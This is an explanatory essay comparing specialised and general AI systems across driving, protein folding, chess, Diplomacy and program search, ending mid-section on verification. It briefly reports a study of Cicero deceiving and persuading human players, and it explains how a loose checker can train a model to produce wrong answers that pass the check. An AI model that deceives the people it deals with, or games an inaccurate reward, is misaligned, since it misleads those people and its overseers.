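Specialised systems still lead at driving cars and predicting protein structures, although general models have overtaken them at olympiad mathematics. Driving was on many lists of AI-complete tasks. Advocates of narrow systems, such as Judah Goldfeder and colleagues, often cite protein structure prediction, but it was not on those lists, so it can't count as an AI-complete task that a narrow system solved.

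### Why driving looked AI-complete

The worry about driving is rare events, such as a sofa falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla sells driver-assistance software, said in 2022 that full self-driving would require solving real-world AI.

A large fleet regularly encounters events that are rare for any one car. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars drove over four million miles a week in February 2026, so an event that happens once every million miles would occur about four times a week.

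### How a Waymo car chooses a path

Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies precise shapes, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain and fog. The cars also have a detailed map, so they can use more of their computing power on whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

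Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the model that drives its cars. One part combines the sensor data into a list of objects and their properties, along with numerical summaries of the scene. Another is a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data, so that it could draw on Gemini's broad knowledge in unusual situations. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead, the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to turn around, even if the next lane is clear.

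A decoder uses the output of both parts to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of slides by Vanhoucke, describes one way Waymo's researchers have made these predictions. Their MotionLM model treats a path as a sentence whose words are small movements. It predicts the paths of several road users together because one's movement can affect another's. For example, if a cyclist swerves left, the car behind will probably brake.

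Finally, a separate program checks the proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo considers this check essential and rejects "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. As Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes, the safety standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, because of its long head start. But an end-to-end network that only drives is still narrow, so the dispute is mostly about how to build a specialised system.

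### Simulators and remote staff

Waymo does much of the training of its driving software in a simulator where other traffic reacts to the car. A model called the Critic flags bad driving, and Waymo uses this feedback in reinforcement learning. Waymo (2026) built its newest simulator from Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D scenes. Genie 3 had learned from a very broad collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can now simulate situations the fleet might never record, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

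When a situation is unclear, a Waymo car can request advice from remote staff, and its software can reject that advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Some American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, but Waymo told Congress that they had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

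Outsiders don't know how often the cars need this help. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies, including Waymo, and all seven refused to say. The report also cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, even though the company's cars can reject remote advice.

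### How general is the driver?

Waymo's driver has a narrow task, producing paths for a car, but both the vision-language model and the simulator began with broad pretraining. Waymo says vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own, so they give the driver hints while faster, specialised parts control the car.

It is hard to tell how much these hints matter, because Waymo has described the component but has not reported how the cars perform without it. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, years before Gemini or Genie 3 existed, so ordinary driving in a fairly easy area did not require broad pretraining of this kind. The strange situations that put driving on the lists may still require it.

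### The safety record on city streets

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. By June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
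|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

At the human rate, Waymo's mileage would have produced about 1,023 crashes with injuries. There were about 182.

The human figures come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any such adjustment, so the large difference does not depend on adjusting for unreported crashes.

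Waymo has an interest in the result, but it has to report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation. Peer-reviewed papers by its staff describe the method. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* and reached the conclusion in the title. The institute isn't a complete outsider, since Waymo's website quotes the institute's research chief under the heading of research partners.

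The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, and the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day. These are reasons to doubt the exact percentage, but they are unlikely to fully explain a gap this large on city streets.

### The freeway closures

Waymo's cars have had more trouble on freeways. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, lists 13 cases from that spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It corrected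 both faults, made the cars slow down near possible construction, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

On 5 November, three more Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on another freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

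Waymo also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

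Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in the freeway closures. Crash statistics would therefore not have included these failures even if they had covered freeways. A low crash rate is good evidence that a system handles common dangers well, but rare situations have little effect on the rate.

### Were these the unforeseen events?

The literal answer is no, because road works are among the most foreseeable problems on a freeway. The Phoenix closures were planned and marked with signs, and by November Waymo had already spent months on the problem.

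A weaker version of the worry fits better: engineers can know about a type of event and still be unable to prepare a system for every form it takes. A person who knows why workers put out cones doesn't need to practise every arrangement of them. School buses have also been hard to prepare for. In September 2025 a Waymo moved off before a bus had retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and Waymo updated its software. NHTSA is now investigating many cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, most of them after the update. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it on ring positions, and it still lost to slightly different rings.

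These cases show that Waymo's first fix was inadequate. People also drive into construction zones, though, and without a comparable human rate we can't tell whether Waymo is worse than people at noticing closures.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 came closer to an unforeseen event. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many came at once that they piled up and waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo's engineers had not planned well enough for so many dark lights at the same time. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if the system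 treats each car separately. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

A specialised system has learned ordinary city driving, and on the available evidence it crashes much less than human drivers do. It is still unclear whether a narrow system can handle unexpected situations, because Waymo relies partly on a model trained with Gemini and partly on people to deal with them.

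### What AlphaFold 2 does

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain usually folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. A computer can't try every possible shape, because even if each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, combinations.

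People didn't think predicting a protein's shape required a humanlike mind, since they can't do it accurately by thinking. Yampolskiy defines an AI problem as one that some human mind can solve, and by that definition predicting a protein's shape arguably isn't an AI problem.

AlphaFold 2, which John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2021, takes a protein's amino acid sequence as input. It searches databases for related sequences from other species and lines them up, and can also use known structures of similar proteins. The related sequences give clues about which parts of the chain touch. Suppose position 12 is usually positively charged and position 80 negatively charged, but in some species both charges are reversed. The two positions probably changed together because they are close enough to attract each other.

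The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of positions in the chain, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It also compares pairs in groups of three, because distances have to be consistent. If positions A and B are each within 5 ångströms of C, they can't be more than 10 ångströms from each other. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) A final part of the network places the amino acids in space. The whole network then runs several more times, with its earlier output as an extra input. It produces 3D coordinates for the protein's atoms, apart from hydrogen, and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

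DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists had been filling since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures by 2020. The researchers also trained the network on about 350,000 of its own predictions for proteins with unknown structures, after filtering out the less confident ones.

### How accurate it was, and where it fails

CASP is a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its main score, GDT, uses the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions:

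GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If those percentages are 80, 92, 98 and 100, the score is 92.5. AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 in 2020 was 92.4. The organisers regarded scores of around 90 as comparable to experimental results. AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

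AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. When DeepMind applied it to nearly all human proteins, it made confident predictions for only 58% of the amino acids, partly because many stretches of protein have no fixed shape. It also leaves out the drugs and other small molecules that attach to proteins. DeepMind added these in AlphaFold 3 in 2024.

Some proteins switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold tends to predict just one. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues tested several versions on seven such proteins that were not in the training data. About 280,000 predictions captured both shapes for only one of the seven. The researchers suspected that some successes on other proteins came from memorised structures. So AlphaFold 2 solved a large and valuable part of the problem, but it did not fully capture how proteins move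 and fold.

### Can general models do it?

General language models working alone have been far behind specialised systems. Alexander Ille and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could write out rough coordinates for single amino acids and a simple spiral chain, which is a much easier task than predicting how a new protein folds.

In 2025 general models were more useful when they used specialist tools. Kyle Swanson, James Zou and colleagues had a team of GPT-4o agents design small antibody-like proteins against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The agents chose a procedure that relied on a version of AlphaFold and two other specialist programs. In this hybrid system, the specialist part predicted the structures. The best teams at CASP16 in 2024 also mostly built on AlphaFold 2 or 3.

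The position in 2026 is less certain, because general models have improved quickly and developers seldom report how well these models predict structures without tools. A convincing test must use unpublished structures, as CASP does, because a model trained on the web may have seen published ones. There is no good public evidence that a general language model has matched AlphaFold on such a test.

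Broad pretraining within biology has worked better. Researchers at Meta pretrained a model on millions of protein sequences by having it predict hidden amino acids, much as BERT predicts hidden words. They used it to build ESMFold, which needs no related sequences and runs much faster than AlphaFold 2. But on the CASP14 proteins ESMFold averaged 0.68 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.85 for AlphaFold 2. In 2025 Apple researchers got competitive results from SimpleFold, which replaces most of AlphaFold's protein-specific design with standard transformer layers. They trained it on experimental structures and about nine million predicted ones. Like AlphaZero, SimpleFold applies a general method to a narrow task, and it can only predict structures.

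### What the two tasks share

Both tasks have a fixed kind of output, a path for a car or a set of coordinates for a protein, so developers could design the whole system around producing it. Developers also had years of relevant data, which Waymo collected itself and DeepMind got mostly from other people's experiments. They could measure progress by counting crashes and driving errors, or by comparing a predicted structure with a measured one.

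Predicting a protein's structure is a much better defined problem than driving. If the protein keeps one shape, there is a right answer, and the sequence contains most of the information needed to find it. A car can take many acceptable paths, and the best one depends on what other people are about to do. Even a good crash record doesn't guarantee that the car will stay out of a closed lane.

The remaining failures in the two fields also need different fixes. Handling road works requires everyday knowledge, such as what a traffic cone means, which is why Waymo has added a model trained with Gemini. To predict proteins that switch shape, researchers probably need better data on moving proteins. Everyday knowledge would not help, so AlphaFold's developers had no similar reason to add such a model.

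Mistakes are also easier to contain in biology than in driving. A researcher who sees a low confidence score can run an experiment before relying on the prediction. A car travelling at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second, so it often has to act before a slower model or a remote worker can answer.

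## Language models at chess, with and without a chess engine

Chess engines, the specialist programs that followed Deep Blue and AlphaZero, still play far better than general language models. By 2026 the best general models could beat many amateurs, but they also tried illegal moves. In October 2026 three researchers at Princeton connected a small language model to the neural network of a chess engine. Their hybrid, QUEEN, plays at roughly grandmaster level and explains its moves in English. Its parts are unusually easy to test separately, which makes it a good case for working out how to assign credit when a general model and a specialist share a task.

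### How well general models play unaided

In 2025 Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, where AI models play games against one another. In its first chess event, the models received only text, with no chess engine and no check on whether their moves were legal. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition, according to Chessdom, and the organisers ran more than 40 matches between each pair of models to rank them. Such a ranking doesn't measure how well the best model plays. The Spectator called the quality of language models' chess "woeful", though it noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification.

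In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) first had language models play against a program that picks legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or move. In 30 games each, 15 reasoning models such as o3 won 45.4% on average, while another 29 models won 0.7%. Those 29 lost 71.9% of their games because they failed to reply with a valid move or command.

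The strongest models then played Dragon, an engine with adjustable strength. At its low reasoning setting, o3 earned a rating of 758, slightly above average for a human player online. In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that newer models such as GPT-5 could play reasonable chess.

Language models still made illegal moves in 2026. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary by Anthropic's Claude of the ChessBench leaderboard, lists a coherence score for each model, which is the share of its moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the best score in July, at 0.915, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810. Since neither share can exceed 1, GPT-5.4 made an illegal move in at most 8.5% of its games, and Gemini in at most 19%.

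Giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. According to the summary, this shows that language models don't keep an adequate picture of the board, but a model could also track the pieces correctly and fail to work out where they can go. Neither explanation accounts for the 27% of moves that were still illegal, since the model only had to copy a move from the list.

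### Why the ratings disagree

Gemini 3.1 Pro has at least three published chess ratings. It is rated 1,149 in the ChessBench results and 1,869 on another leaderboard, as recorded in April by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026), which introduced QUEEN, rates it at 2,201. These ratings do not appear to share a scale, because a player rated 2,201 would be expected to score more than 99% against one rated 1,149 on the same scale.

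Elo ratings only measure strength relative to other players, so a test needs opponents of known or estimated strength to set the scale. Kolasani and colleagues used Dragon's estimated strength on chess.com, which starts at about 250 and rises by 125 with each skill level. Bhaskar and colleagues used the known strength of certain engines on Lichess, which has a different group of players. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues Kolasani and colleagues' test, warns against comparing ratings from different groups of players.

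The test conditions also differed. Kolasani and colleagues let models request the legal moves but gave them no record of the game. Bhaskar and colleagues gave models the current and earlier positions, set them to high reasoning effort, and started every game from one of two standard openings.

Illegal moves can distort a rating even further. Suppose a model plays like a 2,200-rated player but forfeits 19% of its games by making an illegal move. Against opponents rated 1,000, it wins nearly all its other games and scores about 0.81 points per game, which the Elo formula converts into a rating of about 1,250. Against opponents rated 2,200, it scores about 0.4 and gets a rating of about 2,130. The choice of opponents therefore changes its rating by almost 900 points. The formula assumes that a much stronger player almost never loses, but this model forfeits 19% of its games even against weak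 opponents.

Comparing players within one test is safer. The table shows ratings from the QUEEN paper alongside the median Lichess blitz ratings of titled human players. The figure for the engine's network comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026).

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2,987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
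| QUEEN | 2,697 |
| Median FIDE Master | 2,470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 |

Even these numbers are rough, because each model played only 32 games, four against each of eight engines. Games with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost over $15 each. Kolasani and colleagues give a formula for the 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 / √( (ln 10 / 400)² × sum of E(1 − E) )

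E is the player's expected score in each game. Games against much weaker opponents add little information about a player's rating, because E is close to 1 and E(1 − E) is close to 0. QUEEN played 12 of its 32 games against engines rated below 2,100. The formula gives QUEEN's rating a margin of error of about 160 points either way, so it could be weaker than the median International Master or stronger than the median grandmaster. Gemini's 130-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to chance.

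The gap between QUEEN and the unaided general models is too large to be chance. But Bhaskar and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, so Gemini's 2,201 may not have been the best a general model could do that October.

### How QUEEN works

QUEEN uses a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's approach. The network has 240 million parameters and plays at near-superhuman strength without searching ahead. Each of its 15 layers turns the position into 64 lists of numbers, one for each square. The engine normally uses the last layer's lists to give every legal move a probability. Bhaskar and colleagues instead feed the lists from all the layers into SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion parameters and very little chess training.

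The connections use attention, as translation systems do, but the language model weighs squares instead of words. Before writing about a knight on f6, it might give the most weight to Leela's numbers for f6 and for the squares the knight can reach. Each added layer changes the language model's internal numbers h in this way:

new h = h + tanh(α) × (information from Leela)

α starts at 0, and tanh(0) is 0, so at first the added layers don't change the language model's output. As training changes α, information from Leela begins to affect the text.

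Bhaskar and colleagues first trained only these connections, along with new symbols for squares and pieces, and left both models unchanged. They used questions that an ordinary program could answer, such as which piece is on g5 or what captures are possible. Later questions were about the position after up to eight more moves. QUEEN's predecessor got 96% of the hardest kind right.

GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote explanations for 15,000 positions. The researchers kept 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and not a serious mistake, and fine-tuned the hybrid on nearly all of them. The resulting model, PAWN-1, had a rating of 1,782.

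The rest of the improvement came from seven rounds of training modelled on AlphaZero. In each round the model names three promising moves in a position and then explains the position after each one. The method follows the same rule as minimax:

value of a position = the highest of (−value of each next position)

The minus sign is needed because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. If the model rates the three next positions at +1.0, +0.3 and −0.8 pawns for the opponent, the third move is best, and the original position is worth +0.8 pawns to the player. Another general model, Qwen3.8-27B, then merges the three explanations into one that recommends the third move and describes what is wrong with the others. The hybrid trains on many thousands of these merged explanations, so it learns to write similar ones without looking ahead first.

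The researchers used a second engine, Stockfish, to supply a good move when all three moves were poor and to throw out explanations that made the recommended line worse. During a game, QUEEN uses neither Stockfish nor any search.

QUEEN is better at choosing moves than at explaining them. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5 for correct use of chess ideas, QUEEN got 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and Sol itself 3.61. Novaknown points out that Sol was grading its competitors and that no human players were asked. QUEEN's low score is still believable, because in a sample explanation that Bhaskar and colleagues print, it describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although black's knights start on b8 and g8.

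### What each half contributes

Novaknown gives the language model a rating of 514 without the engine. By that figure, adding Leela would raise the rating by 2,183 points, leaving the pair 290 points below Leela alone. On these numbers, the pair's strength at chess came entirely from the specialized engine, and the general model made the engine's play worse.

The conclusion about playing is right, but the gain of 2,183 points compares two different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues measured the 514-point figure by replacing Leela with a written list of the pieces in PAWN-1, an earlier stage than the finished QUEEN. PAWN-1 reached 1,782 points with Leela, so the gain at the same stage is 1,268 points.

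The paper's rating of 514 is also unreliable, because the model lost all 32 games and its weakest opponent was rated 1,978. A player rated 1,200 would expect to score only about a tenth of a point in total from those games, so it would probably lose them all too. Leela's contribution at that stage could have been closer to 600 points than to 1,268.

The puzzles are better evidence, because even a weak player can get some of them right. PAWN-1's first move avoided a serious mistake 73.9% of the time with Leela and 9.7% without it. With Leela but without the early training on questions about the board, the figure was 1.3%. The language model therefore got nothing useful from Leela's numbers until it had learned to interpret them.

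After that, the hybrid gained another 915 points from training the language model and the connections to make better use of the same chess network. The published training settings include no changes to Leela's weights. GPT-5.6 Sol's help was not needed for playing strength. A version that started from explanations built from templates and engine analysis, without a frontier model, was rated higher than QUEEN at each of the first four stages.

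Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether QUEEN simply copies Leela's top move and makes up reasons for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal quality, QUEEN chose Leela's top move 46.2% of the time, another of Leela's top five 39.1% of the time, and something else in the rest, so it doesn't simply repeat Leela's choice. Choosing a different move does little harm in positions like these, but over whole games QUEEN's choices are worse than Leela's. Bhaskar and colleagues call this gap "verbalization debt", meaning the strength lost in putting an expert's knowledge into words.

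If the task is to explain the moves as well as play them, neither Leela nor SmolLM3 can do it alone. Leela can't write a sentence, and SmolLM3 without Leela would be explaining terrible moves.

### Three rules for giving credit

There are at least three rules one might use to decide whether a hybrid's success belongs to the general model or the specialist:

- The removal rule credits the part whose removal does the most harm.
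- The decision rule credits the part that makes the final choice.
- The tool rule counts the whole system as general if the general model chose or built the specialist part.

Leela gets the credit for playing chess under the removal rule, but the language model gets it under the decision rule, because it writes the move and often doesn't choose Leela's top-ranked one. The decision rule's result seems wrong, since nearly all the language model's information about the position comes from Leela. Under the tool rule, QUEEN isn't a general system, because the researchers chose Leela and connected it.

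The tool rule is too generous in other cases. A general model with internet access could download Stockfish and play its moves. Under the rule, this would count as a general model mastering chess, even though Stockfish chose every move. Every earlier win by a narrow system would likewise become a win for general models as soon as a general model could run that system.

A model that builds a tool, rather than using an existing one, has to supply the skill itself. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave language models an hour to write programs that play the video game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best ones, but they won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest programs written by people. The tool rule makes sense only if it separates writing a program like this from picking one that somebody else wrote.

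### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all move at once. Promises aren't binding, and players usually need allies to win. In 2022 researchers at Meta presented Cicero, which played 40 games in an online league where people exchanged written messages. Its average score was 25.8%, roughly twice the 12.4% average of its 82 human opponents.

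Cicero combined a planner with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. Meta had pretrained the model on web text and fine-tuned it on messages from about 40,000 games. On each turn, the planner predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose moves for Cicero that did well against those predictions. The language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. For instance, if Cicero was playing France and planned to move into Burgundy with Germany's support, the model would ask Germany for that support. Other programs filtered out messages that were nonsensical or revealed too much.

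Under the decision rule, the planner, a specialist, gets the credit because it picked the moves and set the purpose of the messages. Under the tool rule, the language model gets no extra credit because Meta's researchers designed the whole arrangement.

The removal rule is harder to apply to Cicero. Without the language model, it couldn't have negotiated, and other players might have ganged up on a silent opponent. If it had lacked the planner instead, it would have written fluent messages but had no good way to choose moves. No league result exists for either half alone, but indirect evidence suggests the planner mattered more for winning. Another Meta program, built for Diplomacy without messages, ranked first in a tournament with 62 human players. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen games between people and Cicero, and reported in 2024 that it outplayed people on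 strategy but was poor at deceiving and persuading them.

In both Cicero and QUEEN, the specialist part probably accounts for most of the playing strength, but the full task also needs the language model. Neither language model was very general by the end. Meta had fine-tuned Cicero's to write Diplomacy messages, and the Princeton researchers had trained QUEEN's on chess explanations for seven rounds.

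### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. General-purpose Gemini models suggest changes to the code, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version. It keeps a varied collection of good versions, includes some of them in later prompts to Gemini, and repeats the cycle.

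One of its discoveries was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method from 1969. Here the scorer had to check that a candidate gave the right answer and count its multiplications.

The decision rule credits the scorer here because it determines which versions survive. This is an odd result, since a program that counts multiplications can't find a way to use fewer. The same problem arises with AlphaProof, where Lean determines whether a proof is valid but doesn't suggest any of its steps. In Cicero, by contrast, the planner worked out the possible moves as well as making the final choice.

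AlphaEvolve needs both Gemini to make suggestions and the scorer to tell real improvements from plausible failures. Under the tool rule, the system doesn't count as general because the user wrote the scorer. Gemini, a general model, does get credit for writing the multiplication method, which is a very narrow program.

| System and task | Removal rule | Decision rule | Tool rule |
|---|---|---|---|
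| QUEEN, playing chess | specialist | general model | not general |
| QUEEN, playing and explaining | both | general model | not general |
| Cicero, Diplomacy with messages | both | specialist | not general |
| AlphaEvolve, finding programs | both | specialist | not general, though Gemini built the product |

The removal rule gives the most sensible verdicts, but a verdict of "both" isn't very informative. The rule is more useful if one replaces a part with the best available substitute instead of removing it. For AlphaEvolve, a competent programmer can usually write another scorer once the goal is clear. Gemini is harder to replace, because random changes to a program mostly break it, and DeepMind found that AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a smaller language model. Under this version of the rule, the credit goes mainly to Gemini, the general model.

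QUEEN, which combines a language model with the chess engine Leela, plays better when Leela's own output layer replaces the language model, and its play is ruined when a written list of pieces replaces Leela. Its strength at chess should therefore still be attributed to Leela, the specialist system. Whether Cicero's success at Diplomacy should be attributed to specialist or general components depends on how well it would play with substitutes, such as a newer general model writing the messages or choosing the moves, and nobody has tested these in the same league.

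## Does cheap verification separate the narrow victories from the general ones

Specialist systems still lead at chess, Go, driving and predicting protein structures, while general models lead at open-ended questions, translation and olympiad mathematics. One popular explanation is cheap verification, the ability to check automatically, quickly and at low cost whether an output is right or good, but it explains the board games better than the other tasks. The reasoning is that a program can practise by itself at a task it can check, so specialist systems may be enough for those tasks while the rest need broad pretraining. However, general models have taken the lead at some of the most checkable tasks, and specialist systems have matched people at several that are hard to check.

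### The hypothesis and its sources

The verification hypothesis makes two claims:

- If a task has an exact simulator or an automatic check, a specialist can match people at it without broad pretraining.
- If a task has neither, no system will match people at it without broad pretraining.

A stronger version adds that specialists will stay ahead at checkable tasks.

The emphasis on checking is older than language models. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) that an AI system can maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Many early chess programs followed their programmers' rules about which moves suit which positions, and the rules interfered with one another more as their number grew. Deep Blue could instead test a move by searching ahead. Sutton thought large databases of everyday facts, such as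 "birds have wings", would always be unreliable, because only people could find the errors in them.

In his 2024 Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed three signs that a problem suits AI. The problem has an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator.

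The best-known recent version of this idea is "verifier's law", which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks, such as Sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. Others are harder to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in seconds, for example, but testing it takes years. Wei gives five conditions, which Go meets and translation mostly doesn't.

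| Wei's condition | Go | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | the rules decide who won | translators often disagree |
| Checking takes seconds | a program counts the score | a bilingual reader needs minutes |
| Many checks can run at once | thousands of games in parallel | there are only so many readers |
| The check closely tracks quality | it is always right about who won | automatic scores can pick the wrong winner |
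| The check can rank many solutions | average results over many games | readers can score from 0 to 100 |

For a system to improve by guessing and checking, the check must also show how close a wrong answer was. It is easy to check two proposed factors of a 600-digit number by multiplying them, but the result doesn't show how close a wrong pair was.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter list of requirements in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) reposted. A system must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Unlike Wei, Karpathy considers the resources needed to make an attempt as well as those needed to check it. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's olympiad model, pointed out in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that if a model thinks for a month, testing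 it takes a month, however quickly one can mark the answer.

Wei and Karpathy claim only that some AI system will learn to do checkable tasks, not that these tasks favour narrow systems. The second claim needs separate evidence, though it seemed a natural inference when AlphaZero was the main example.

### Why checking helps

A program with an automatic check can practise as much as its developers can afford. Bengio and colleagues describe how language models do this in mathematics and programming by proposing solutions and training on the ones that pass. In fields such as creative writing or strategic planning, a model that trains on its own unchecked output may accumulate errors from round to round.

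The reward also has to be accurate. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the check accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the check accepts 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones. Only 17% of the rewarded attempts are right, so the model mainly learns to produce wrong answers that pass the check.

An exact check also lets a system search through many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

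1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being right, 500 attempts have an over 99% chance of including at least one right answer. Without a check, the system would have the same 500 answers but no way to pick a right one. DeepMind's AlphaCode systems for programming contests relied on making many attempts and checking them, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The systems wrote up to a million programs for a problem and submitted ten. AlphaCode 2, which DeepMind built on Gemini, did better than 85% of competitors on CodeForces.

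### What counts as a check?

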